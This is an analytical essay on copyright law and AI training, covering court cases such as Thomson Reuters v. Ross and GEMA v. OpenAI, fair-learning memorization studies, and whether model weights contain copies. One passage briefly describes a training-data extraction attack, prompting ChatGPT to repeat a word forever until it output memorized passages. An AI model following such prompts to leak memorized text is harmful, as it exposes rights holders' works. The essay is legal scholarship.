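LAION, a German nonprofit, published a dataset of nearly six billion links to pictures on the web, each with a caption, for others to use in training image models. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued it for copying one of his pictures. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024, relying on the exception for scientific research. The regional appeals court upheld the result in December 2025 and allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

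Companies cite the case for more than it decided. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, writes in its *Update on AI and Copyright* (2026) that there is "broad agreement" that Article 4 applies to AI training, as the Hamburg court acknowledged. The first judges did say they were unpersuaded by the kind of distinction Dornis and Stober draw. But LAION had not trained a generative model on Kneschke's picture. It had downloaded the picture, used software to check that the caption matched, and recorded the link. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that LAION's developers say they discarded the images afterwards. Checking a caption against a picture is analysis by almost anyone's definition, so the decision settles little about a developer who trains a model to produce pictures.

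#### Like Company v. Google

Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, brought the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. It had published an article about a singer who dreamed of keeping dolphins at Lake Balaton. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarize the article, and it described a special pool and gave its dimensions, none of which was in the article. Like Company sued under the right that press publishers have over online use of their publications, which is separate from copyright. In April 2025 the Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice. Two of them were whether training reproduces protected text and, if so, whether the mining exception permits it.

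On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the judges, recommended that the Court refuse to answer those two questions. He reasoned that nothing showed Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of them. He answered the questions anyway, for completeness. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026) summarises his view that the mining exception generally permits the free use of protected works for training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) also concludes that such training involves acts of reproduction, and warns that his views on the hypothetical questions are sometimes provisional.

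An adviser to Europe's highest court accepts that training copies protected works but still thinks that the exception covers it. His position is awkward for Dornis and Stober, and also for those defenders of AI companies who deny that training copies any expression. He proposed a stricter test for the chatbot's answers. An answer that only relates the facts does not infringe, but one that recognisably reuses the article's form, so that the reader no longer needs the original, can infringe. A court can apply that test by comparing the answer with the article. As of November 2026 the judges were still deliberating, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

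### Means and ends

Models are trained to predict the author's exact words, but the developer's purpose may be to build a model that can answer questions, translate, and write about things no one has written about before. Whether the argument from the loss succeeds depends largely on whether a court examines the training method or the developer's purpose.

If courts judge the means, then training any language model on protected text is an expressive use, even if the model retained none of the text or its owner uses it only to sort spam. No experiment on the weights would be needed to show this, because the training formula is public knowledge. But under this reading, uses that courts have held fair would also count as expressive. Turnitin's software processed students' exact sentences, and Accolade copied Sega's code exactly, yet both companies won on fair use because they wanted something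 other than the expression. A critic can answer that neither company adjusted a program until it became more likely to produce the text. That difference is real, but the critic would have to explain why it matters when the finished model repeats none of the text.

If courts judge training by its purpose, a developer can argue that next-word prediction is an exercise for building general ability and point, as OpenAI does, to its tests on unseen text. A developer that wanted only to reproduce its library would not need such tests, because it could simply store the files. But the developer could still lose, because general ability includes the ability to write good prose. Anthropic bought well-written books because its customers wanted good writing, and a court could call that an expressive purpose even if the model retained no sentence from the books.

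The European phrase "aimed at" leaves the same choice open, and it helps Dornis and Stober only if the aim belongs to the procedure and not to the company. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, urge the judges in *Like Company* to be cautious and to understand correctly how next-token prediction works. That is good advice, but even a perfect understanding of the procedure would not settle whose aim counts.

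### Learning style from exact words

Defenders also reply that people learn to write in much the same way. In his autobiography, Benjamin Franklin says that as a boy he took essays from *The Spectator*, noted the gist of each sentence, put the notes aside for a few days, and tried to write the essays out again in full. He then compared his version with the original and corrected his faults. Training a language model closely resembles this exercise, because the model also tries to reproduce the exact text and is adjusted according to its errors. Few people would say that Franklin took the essayists' expression, since what he kept was an ability to write.

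The Copyright Office was not persuaded by comparisons with human learning. It said that a student may not copy every book in a library in order to learn, and that developers should get no more latitude because a computer does the copying. That argument is stronger against a company that used pirated books than against one that bought them. The Office added that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, shaped by their own personalities and histories, whereas training starts from perfect copies and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed and scale. Speed and scale bear on the market for books. The remark about imperfect impressions addresses the point on which the two sides disagree, but it compares a person's memory with the developer's training files. The fair comparison is with the model's weights, which may not retain those files perfectly.

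### What the weights would have to hold

A well-read stranger could predict many of the words on a page of a novel, using grammar for the small words and general facts for others, such as the name of a capital city. But they could not know from general knowledge that the author wrote "crimson" in a particular sentence. A model that had learned only what books have in common would spread its probability over several colours. If a model's weights instead make "crimson" nearly certain, and do the same for the words that follow, they hold something specific to that passage.

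Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told the Copyright Office that a model cannot store its training images on a large scale. One version of the image generator Stable Diffusion is a 4-gigabyte file, while the smallest version of the LAION dataset behind it contains about 80,000 gigabytes of pictures. That leaves about two bytes per picture, too little for any compression method to store them all. The model could still store some of them, because the space need not be shared equally. When researchers prompted Stable Diffusion with "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, it produced a nearly identical copy of a portrait from its training data.

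European scholars disagree about whether training reproduces protected expression. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, argue that training encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. Dornis and Lucchi (2025), in *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, argue that training may involve reproduction. The Copyright Office said that copying a model's weights infringes only if the weights have retained substantial protectable expression from the work in question.

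Experiments can test the claim that a model has taken an author's expression, and not merely used it during training. This claim means that the finished weights hold the protected form of particular works, not only grammar, facts and ideas. A critic who relies only on the means of training doesn't need to know whether they do.

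## The view that purpose lies in the developer's conduct

Some judges and lawyers think a court can decide most cases without resolving the dispute over what AI training does to a book. In their view, a company shows its purpose by what it copies, what it builds with the copies and whom it sells the result to. The evidence is in contracts, emails, price lists and advertisements, and it would be the same whether the model had learned grammar or memorized whole paragraphs.

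### *Warhol v. Goldsmith*

In the United States, the main support for this view is the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, which concerned Warhol's portrait of Prince. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid Goldsmith $400 for one illustration based on her photograph, but Warhol made fifteen more works from it. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to print one of them, an orange silkscreen, on the cover of a commemorative issue, and paid Goldsmith nothing.

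The trial judge had ruled for the foundation because Warhol had given the portrait a new meaning, turning a vulnerable young man into an icon. Seven of the nine justices thought this was not enough and asked what the 2016 licence was for. Photographers license portraits of celebrities to magazines that run stories about those celebrities, and the foundation had done the same with a portrait of the same man.

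Under the resulting rule, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Breaking Court Rules That Developers Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI* summarises it, the first fair use factor will often weigh against a commercial user whose purpose is the same as the original's or very similar, unless the user has another justification for copying. The concern is substitution, because a work that serves the same purpose as the original is more likely to take its customers. A computer measurement of how closely the silkscreen matched the photograph would have helped to show whether Warhol had taken protected expression, but not what the foundation was selling in 2016.

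### How Ross trained its search engine

The Ross case, in which Thomson Reuters sued a startup for copying Westlaw's headnotes, is the fullest application of this approach to AI so far. Ross's founders wanted lawyers to be able to ask a question in ordinary English and get the relevant passages from court opinions. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), Ross first asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to train on Westlaw, and Thomson Reuters refused.

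Ross then hired a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, to write training material. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), LegalEase produced about 25,000 memos. Each had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters based questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes because, one witness said, this was "an easy way" to frame them. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore gained the editors' judgement about which passage answered which question, as well as their wording.

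In the District of Delaware's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), Thomson Reuters said the memo questions were essentially headnotes with question marks added, while Ross said lawyers had drafted them under the headnotes' influence. The trial court settled part of this dispute by comparing texts. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely resembled the memo questions but differed significantly from the opinions. The judge checked these and found that no reasonable juror could deny that 2,243 had been copied. Thomson Reuters had claimed infringement of 21,787 headnotes, and the judge left the rest for trial, according to the ABA Journal.

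The finished tool searched about ten million court opinions, which nobody owns, and returned passages from them, but it could not write anything new. Ross advertised it in direct comparison with Westlaw, and some law firms switched. ROSS Intelligence (2025) told the appeals court that it had used only 0.076% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes and that no answer contained any Westlaw content. The company had closed in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit.

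### Two rulings by the same judge

Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge, ruled on the case twice. In 2023 he left fair use to a jury. He wrote that Ross's copying was transformative if its AI only studied language patterns in the headnotes to learn how to produce quotations from opinions, but not if Ross used the headnotes to get its AI to reproduce the editors' creative drafting. A jury would have had to hear evidence on what the software had learned.

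In February 2025 Bibas changed his mind. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, he now thought the remaining disputes were about how to apply the law, not about historical facts, intentions or predictions. He could therefore rule without a jury. He found that the first factor (purpose) and the fourth (market harm) favoured Thomson Reuters and the other two favoured Ross. On the third factor, the amount used, the law firm Finnegan explains that he counted only what the public could see, and users of the tool saw no headnotes.

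In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), Matthew Sag called the finding on purpose "puzzling". Bibas had accepted that the tool produced court opinions and not headnotes, but found that it did not have a different purpose from the headnotes. Sag also objected that Bibas had not considered *iParadigms*, *HathiTrust* or *Google Books*, which concerned plagiarism checking and book search. The objection is strong if purpose depends on what reaches the audience, but weaker under *Warhol*, which also requires a court to consider whether the new product serves the same function as the old one.

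### The Third Circuit's decision

A three-judge panel heard Ross's appeal on 11 June 2026. Ross's lawyer had just begun to explain how the company trained its model when Judge Restrepo interrupted to ask about market harm, according to the transcript filed with the Third Circuit (2026). Thomson Reuters's lawyer urged the panel to look at purpose and not at how the technology worked, according to MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use not copyrightability*. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that Ross conceded its product and Westlaw's were "at some level" the same to a user.

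On 29 September the panel upheld Bibas's ruling. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and found that Ross had used the headnotes for a "highly similar purpose". *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's article, quotes her reasoning. The judge accepted that using headnotes inside a training process, where no customer saw them, was "arguably" slightly different from displaying them. But Westlaw used headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a platform that did the same. She therefore thought the use was "minimally transformative, at best".

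She distinguished *Google Books* because Google's tool could lead readers to buy a book, while Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. In *Sega* and similar software cases, the copier needed the copies to reach unprotected functional parts of a program, but Ross could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions it already had. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying", she wrote. Bibas had found that the third factor favoured Ross. She found that it weighed against Ross, which had taken more than it needed because it had free opinions available and no transformative purpose.

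Five months earlier, in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, the same court considered a website that had republished the full text of copyrighted technical standards after governments incorporated them into building codes. The judges held that this was probably fair use, because the site's purpose was to tell people what the law is. Ross lost even though it showed the public none of the headnotes. According to Sterne Kessler, the outcomes differed partly because the standards body had failed to prove that UpCodes took its market.

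Dave Hansen, in the Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), argues that the court got merger wrong and did a disservice to fair use. Under merger, copyright does not protect a phrase when there are only a few ways to express its idea. Westlaw limits most headnotes to 800 characters and tells its editors to generally follow the court's own language, which may leave few ways to state a point of law accurately. The judges thought the editors had enough choice, since they decide which points matter and how to word them. If Hansen is right, Ross took nothing protected and the court should never have reached the question of its purpose.

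The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) draws the opposite lesson, as its title indicates. Ross's tool was not generative, but Law360 reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in the pending AI cases to test the panel's reasoning almost immediately.

Much depends on how broadly a court describes a purpose. "Helping researchers find relevant law" covers both Westlaw and Ross. "Entertaining the owners of a Sega console" would cover both Sega and Accolade, and Accolade won, so a shared purpose at that level can't be enough to defeat fair use. The argument therefore has to rely heavily on the distinction between necessary and convenient copying. The broad description at least suited Ross, which sold one product to one kind of customer. A general chatbot writes emails, translates contracts and tells bedtime stories,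 so its purpose varies from customer to customer.

### Why a test of Ross's model would not have changed the result

If an expert had shown that Ross's model retained nothing from the 2,243 headnotes except information about which passages answer which questions, Ross would still have been selling a replacement for Westlaw. Its contractor would still have copied the headnotes into the memos before any training, and Ross did not contest on appeal that it was responsible for that copying. If the expert had instead found all 2,243 headnotes stored word for word in the model, Thomson Reuters could have complained about that copy too, but it won without doing so.

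An experiment on the tool's performance would have been more relevant. Ross could have trained the same software on questions written from the free opinions and compared the search results. If the results were as good, that would have confirmed that Ross did not need the headnotes, which would have helped Thomson Reuters. If they were much worse, Ross could have argued that it did need them, though the judges might have replied that wanting better results is not the kind of necessity that *Sega* concerned. Even that result would not have changed how Ross advertised the tool or who its customers were.

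### The fair learning standard

In *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose judging developers by their conduct while still using measurements. They define "fair learning" as "a training regime that does not substantially increase the memorization of copyrighted data". A court would examine each training decision, such as which texts to include or how often to repeat them, and ask whether it made the model memorize much more. Lemley and Casey used "fair learning" differently, for copying that aims at the unprotected parts of a work.

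The idea comes partly from product liability, where a court may ask whether a design choice caused an injury. It also has some precedent in fair use. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a trial court excused Google's stored copies of web pages partly because Google respected the industry's standard method for refusing such copying. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), showing small, low-resolution thumbnails instead of the full pictures in its image search helped Google's case.

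A lawsuit would begin as usual, with the author proving ownership and copying. The court could then require the developer to show that its training decisions had not contributed substantially to memorization, since only the developer has the data and the records. Once the developer had disclosed the details and an analysis, the author would have to point to a specific unfair decision or a gap in the analysis. The judge would decide how much memorization is too much. Wei and colleagues set no number and accept that courts could move the threshold to favour either side.

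#### The Pythia analysis

The training data for Pythia, a family of open models, is one example of what the evidence might look like. The data, called the Pile, combines 22 datasets, and its makers repeated the ones they considered best, so the models trained on Wikipedia, for example, up to three times. *The New York Times* alleges that OpenAI and Microsoft gave its articles extra weight in a similar way.

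The makers of the Pile had randomly held some documents out of training, which created something close to a clinical trial. Wei and colleagues took up to 1,000 documents from each dataset on each side of the split and measured how well the version with 6.9 billion weights predicted their opening 256 tokens. They fitted a simple regression:

$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta D_i + \epsilon_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is the memorization score of document $i$, $D_i$ is 1 if the document was in the training data and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon_i$ is everything else that affects the score. Because documents were randomly assigned to be in or out of the training data, $\beta$ estimates how training on a document changed its score. One of the scores is the average loss on the 20% of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability, and a lower loss suggests more memorization.

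On Wikipedia the average was 5.377 for articles in the training data and 5.401 for held-out ones, which means the model typically gave each of these difficult tokens about a 1 in 216 chance if it had trained on the article and 1 in 222 if it had not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.144 to 0.095, so the true difference could well be zero. The same is true of 19 of the 22 datasets. The clearest exception is a collection of emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, where the chances were 1 in 215 and 1 in 337. Wei and colleagues concluded that repeating a document a few times had very little effect on how well Pythia memorized it.

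This is good evidence about the average document but weaker evidence about any particular one, because an average over a thousand texts could hide a few heavily memorized ones. For Books3, a dataset of books, the interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect. The comparison is also between training on a document and leaving it out, so it does not separate the effect of the second and third training passes from that of the first.

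Lawsuits are often about a whole body of work, and nobody had trained a second Pythia without, say, the books. Wei and colleagues estimated the effect indirectly. They cut a sample of 4.4% of the Pile into passages of 50 tokens and counted how many similar passages, or neighbours, the average passage from each dataset had. Datasets with more neighbours had lower loss (a correlation of −0.68 across the 22 datasets). They then calculated how the loss would change if a dataset's own passages no longer counted as its neighbours:

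$$Y' - Y = \beta\,(\log N' - \log N)$$

$N$ is the number of neighbours with the dataset included, $N'$ is the number without it, and $\beta$ is the slope fitted to the 22 datasets. The slope is negative, so losing neighbours raises the predicted loss. For most datasets, including the books, the prediction hardly changed, because most of their neighbours came from other datasets. The prediction rose noticeably for PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, and for FreeLaw, a collection of court opinions.

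Wei and colleagues warn that this second analysis shows only a correlation, since datasets with many neighbours may be easier to predict for other reasons. The number of neighbours was also a poor guide to exact repetition of text (a correlation of 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance). A further difficulty is that the scores count any text the model has retained, whether or not copyright protects it. One of the largest effects in the study was for FreeLaw, whose court opinions are mostly not protected and were free for Ross to use.

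#### Planting texts in Hubble

Unlike Pythia's training data, the data for *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) was designed for this kind of study. The Hubble models are open, have 1 billion or 8 billion weights, and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each has a twin that differs only because the researchers planted extra texts in its training data, including passages from out-of-copyright books and recent Wikipedia articles. They first removed documents in the ordinary data that matched the planted ones, then randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The planted texts made up 0.08% of the smaller training set. Because the number of repetitions was random, its effect can be separated from that of the passage's own predictability.

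Given the same number of copies of a text, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the rest of the training data. The larger models also began to memorize after fewer copies than the smaller ones.

Memorization also depended on when the texts appeared in training. In six more models with 1 billion weights, the researchers planted the texts during only part of the training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained on them throughout. Wei and colleagues recommend that developers dilute sensitive text in a larger collection and put it early in the training.

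Dilution is awkward as advice on copyright because a developer could dilute the novels by copying many more authors' work, not only by adding text that nobody owns. Each author's book would then be less memorized, and the training would look fairer under the standard, even though the company had copied more.

The larger Hubble models memorized popular books only slightly better than obscure ones, and the smaller models memorized them no better. Llama, by contrast, reproduced the first Harry Potter novel and not *Sandman Slim*. In Hubble's training data, a famous passage and an obscure one could have the same number of copies, while on the open web the famous one has far more. The results are consistent with repetition explaining most of the difference, though Hubble used short passages and a training set about thirty times smaller than Llama 3's.

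Whether the model appeared to have memorized a passage also depended on the measure. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss on Wikipedia passages showed memorization after 4 copies, but a test of exact continuation detected none until 16. A developer whose data held ten copies of an article could pass the continuation test and fail the loss test. Wei and colleagues conclude that numerical measures are unlikely to be useful on their own in copyright disputes.

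### Foresight and intention

The fair learning standard depends on what a decision did to the model, which the developer may not have known. Repeating Wikipedia three times made almost no difference to how much of it Pythia memorized, though repetition looks like an obvious way to cause memorization. Meta trained Llama 3 with extra emphasis on high-quality text towards the end, which looks like an ordinary way to improve a product, but the Hubble results suggest that text placed at the end is at the greatest risk of being memorized. A court that applied the standard strictly might excuse a developer who tried to make a model memorize articles and failed, and blame one who only wanted the model to write better.

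American product liability law has often asked whether the maker could have foreseen the danger and reduced it with a reasonable alternative design. A similar rule would work better for AI developers than a test of effects alone, and published experiments would help show what they could have foreseen. For example, developers have had less excuse for not knowing about the effects of training data order since the Hubble study appeared in October 2025. The rule would have to cover what a developer ought to have tested, though, or the safest legal policy would be to test nothing. The proposal to put the burden of proof on developers would partly solve this problem, because a developer with no records would lose.

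Intention is harder to check. Two companies could train the same model on the same data in the same order, with the novels at the end, one because it wanted a chatbot that could recite them and the other because an engineer sorted the folders by name. With identical software, hardware and random settings, they would get identical weights, and every experiment on the models would give the same result. As with the duplicated novels, a court would need the companies' records to tell them apart. If purpose means what the company was trying to do, the experiment can at most show that the order of the data made a difference.

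Wei and colleagues ask developers to hold back a random sample of their data, as the makers of the Pile did, so that experts can later measure what a decision caused. This precaution is easy to take, and it would give a company better evidence than any that now exists for the commercial models in court. It would not have saved Ross, which would still have been advertising a substitute for Westlaw even if tests had shown that its model memorized none of the 2,243 headnotes and so met the fair learning standard.

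## Whether a memorized work is a copy

The judges in the Ross case never had to decide whether Ross's model contained the headnotes, because the contractor had already copied them into the memos. The question matters more to an author who sues a chatbot developer. If a model's weights contain a copy of her novel, the developer reproduced the novel by making the model, even if no customer ever sees a line of it, and anyone who downloads the weights reproduces it again.

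Learning from a book and storing it would both consist of changes to the same weights, though lawyers usually ask which of the two a model does. Training on a novel changes the weights slightly, and experiments can show whether that change is enough for the model to reproduce the novel. A court still has to decide how easily, and with how much help from the user, the model must reproduce the text before the weights count as a copy.

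### Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition

Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece.

"Reconstruct" covers any method, including methods nobody has invented yet. At present the only effective one is to prompt the model and read what it produces. In 2023 a team led by Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to output passages of its training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that the model had contained those passages all along. They compare it to the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in 79 CE. The scrolls were always copies of their texts, even though they were too fragile to unroll and scholars have only recently begun to read them with scanners and machine learning.

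This makes memorization much easier to prove than to rule out. One successful extraction shows that a model has memorized a passage, but a thousand failed attempts don't rule it out unless the passage was never in the training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann expect courts to handle this uncertainty as they handle others, with expert witnesses and rules about who has to prove what.

"Near-exact" allows for small differences, such as the graininess of the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz that researchers extracted from Stable Diffusion. Cooper and Grimmelmann set no numerical threshold because copyright law has none. A federal court in Texas held that the words "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug were enough to infringe the film's copyright, while an appeals court held that copyright did not protect the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant".

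To test whether a model has memorized a "substantial portion" of a work, researchers often look for a match of fifty tokens, or about 25 words of English. A match that long is very unlikely to occur by chance, so it is good evidence of memorization. It is weaker evidence of infringement, since copyright may not protect so short a passage by itself.

The words "specific piece" exclude things that a model puts together from many sources. Someone used an OpenAI image generator to draw Darth Vader having a bike accident in Telford, England. No such picture existed before, so the model can't have memorized it, but the drawing might still infringe the copyright in the character. A model can also memorize something without infringing copyright, such as an alphabetical list of the fifty states, which no one owns.

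### From memorization to a copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it, because the Copyright Act defines a copy by whether people can get the work out of it, with or without a machine. They do not conclude that the model infringes, since fair use may excuse the copy. They think relying on fair use is a better way to protect developers than denying that the copy exists.

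The economist Tyler Cowen had mocked this kind of reasoning. He wrote that, with precise enough instructions for measuring a toothpick and converting the measurements into English, one could find the lead article of *The New York Times* in it, so the newspaper should sue the toothpick company. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that the article would be in the instructions, since different instructions could produce any text from the same toothpick. They accept that some prompts work like this. ChatGPT will repeat the opening monologue of a *Star Trek* series if the user types it in first, but it repeats a parody they wrote for the purpose equally well, so the repetition doesn't show that the model memorized the monologue. However, when the user types the beginning of a *Times* article and the model supplies the next several hundred words, those words must have come from the weights.

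Another objection is that a model could be a kind of printing plate rather than a copy. It relies on section 503 of the Copyright Act, which allows a court to impound infringing copies and, in a separate clause, the "plates, molds, matrices" and other articles used to make them. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that this clause also lists film negatives and master tapes. They find it hard to imagine a court excusing someone who sold a stolen photograph in the form of a negative.

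They think a comparison with ordinary files is stronger. Anyone can open a JPEG image with standard software, without knowing what it shows. Anyone can also easily list what is in a folder of JPEGs. Nobody can do that with a model's weights.

### Judging only what a model outputs

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), computer scientists and lawyers at two Israeli universities, consider this difference decisive. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, they argue that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement under US law, and that researchers and courts should examine a model's outputs rather than its weights.

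They accept that the weights encode information about the training data, but deny that this makes the weights a copy. Their example is an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key. It contains exactly as much information as a readable PDF, yet they think it is arguably not a copy, because nobody can get the work back. Courts have called PDF and MP3 files copies because ordinary software turns them back into the work. Extracting a work from a model is less reliable, and it usually requires some knowledge of what one is looking for. Researchers who got passages of *The Great Gatsby* out of a model did so by prompting it with other passages from the book.

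Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to experiments in which computers use a scan of someone's brain activity to reconstruct the picture the person is looking at. The scan contains information about the picture, but few people would say the brain contains a copy of it. The software fills in what the scan leaves out by using the many natural images it has been exposed to.

They also stress the user's role. In *Cablevision*, the Second Circuit held that a cable company's subscribers, not the company, made the recordings when they chose programmes to record on the company's equipment. By analogy, the person who prompts a model would make the copy.

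#### Lemley and Cooper's reply

Lemley and Cooper answer that the brain-scan comparison leaves out an important difference. The brain experiments use a second system, trained on pictures, to turn the signal into an image, while in an extraction experiment the model under test writes the passage itself. The prompt affects whether the model outputs a memorized passage, but it cannot put the passage into the weights.

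A careful experiment also has to rule out chance. Cooper, Lemley and their co-workers measured how likely models were to produce passages they could not have memorized, because the passages came from books published after training, such as later volumes in a series. The probabilities ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻¹⁶, whereas the team regards one in a thousand as strong evidence of memorization.

This is a good reply to the brain scan example but not to the encrypted PDF example, which raises a question about access. Even if a court knows that a passage came from the weights, it still has to decide how hard the passage can be to retrieve before the weights no longer count as a copy of it.

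The *Cablevision* argument is also weaker than it looks, because that case was about who made a recording. If training put a passage into the weights, the developer did this before any user typed a prompt. Lemley and Cooper do mention that a court might still hold that the developer did not make the copy in the legal sense, since nobody decided to make that particular one.

Haviv and colleagues add that models often memorize generic or barely protected material. Lemley and Cooper agree, but they and others have extracted long passages of novels. Haviv and colleagues concede that some models do contain copies. A nearest-neighbour program, for instance, stores its training data and answers a question by looking up the most similar example.

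The two groups agree that a model can contain a copy but disagree about what would prove it. Haviv and colleagues want a test that, like an ordinary PDF reader, needs no prior knowledge of the work, and they admit that designing one would be difficult. The test's result might depend on whether a book's first sentence counts as prior knowledge. Llama 3.1 70B produces nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from a short piece of its opening, which is not much more than a person needs to type to find a file by name.

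### Two rulings in November 2025

Two European courts, ruling a week apart, reached opposite answers on whether a memorized work is a copy. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. In Munich, GEMA, a German society that licenses music for songwriters, had sued OpenAI.

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled in GEMA's case over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The judges compared the answers with the lyrics and thought the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. They also relied heavily on computer science research into memorization, as Haviv and colleagues note. They held that the model's weights contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the weights express the lyrics only as probabilities.

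OpenAI could not rely on the European exception for text and data mining. The judges accepted that the exception covers copies made to analyse a text, but thought that keeping the lyrics in the finished model served no analysis. A finding about the weights therefore helped to settle a legal question about purpose. The judges could decide that the exception did not cover the retained lyrics without finding that OpenAI wanted a model that could recite songs.

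The High Court in London had ruled on 4 November. Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and had also dropped its copyright claim over the model's outputs. It still argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the model there. Getty said the model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed, and did not argue that the weights stored its photographs. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this argument, holding that something that has never contained a copy of a work cannot be an infringing copy of it. Lemley and Cooper quote a passage of the judgment which says that the weights do not directly store the pixels of the training images, and that one image has "only a limited impact" on them.

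The two courts had very different evidence. In Munich the judges could compare ChatGPT's answers with the songs. In London the judge heard technical experts, but on the point she had to decide, nobody asked her to match a picture from the model with a photograph from Getty's archive. Getty got the model to produce its watermark, but Haviv and colleagues point out that Getty did so with prompts that imitated the wording and structure of its own captions. Lemley and Cooper describe the cases as involving different models, different kinds of work and different evidence, so both results could be right. The remark about limited impact is probably true of a typical photograph but not of the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, so it would be a mistake to read the London judgment as showing that image models never retain a picture.

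#### The Suno ruling and the appeals

The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs from short descriptions. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' newsletter The Freelance, reports that the judges found four kinds of infringement of six sample songs, including memorization in the model. The judges reasoned that the model copies the songs because people can retrieve them from it, and compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail to save space.

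The Munich court also applied American law to the training, which had taken place in the United States, and after about thirty pages on fair use found that Suno had infringed under that law too. Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around its download restrictions. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that the company must pay damages, and The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that it may no longer produce close imitations of the six songs without permission.

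Neither of the November 2025 rulings is final. OpenAI's appeal was pending when Lemley and Cooper wrote in the summer of 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* explains that Getty has asked the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable. That appeal cannot settle whether training a model in the UK infringes, because Getty gave up that claim.

The Court of Justice of the European Union may not settle the matter soon either, if it follows its adviser and declines to answer the questions about training in *Like Company v. Google*.

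### The functional test

Lemley and Cooper predict that American judges will treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work from it with relatively little effort. They base this prediction on comparisons between models and older technologies.

A compressed picture file is a copy even though it omits some of the original, and it produces the same imperfect picture every time someone opens it. A model's weights are just as stable, but the same prompt may produce a passage on one attempt and something else on the next. The law requires the work itself to be stable, and stable weights don't guarantee that. In 2011 the Seventh Circuit held that a garden was too changeable to count as fixed. Lemley and Cooper think that decision went too far, since people plan gardens and can roughly reproduce them from the plans.

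Video games are a closer comparison, because what appears on the screen depends on the player. Courts have still protected the resulting sequences of images, because the player can only combine images and rules that are already in the game. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (Ninth Circuit, 1998), a company sold new levels for someone else's game. The level files contained none of the game's artwork but specified which artwork the game should display, and the court held that they infringed. *No Man's Sky*, by contrast, generates a planet, partly at random, when a player arrives there. Lemley and Cooper expect that a court would not regard an unvisited planet as already being in the game.

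A work stored in an ordinary file can be retrieved with only the file's name. Microsoft Word is at the far end of the range. Someone could use it to type every novel ever written, and the digits of pi may include *Hamlet* somewhere, but neither contains these works in any useful sense, because one would have to supply the text to find it.

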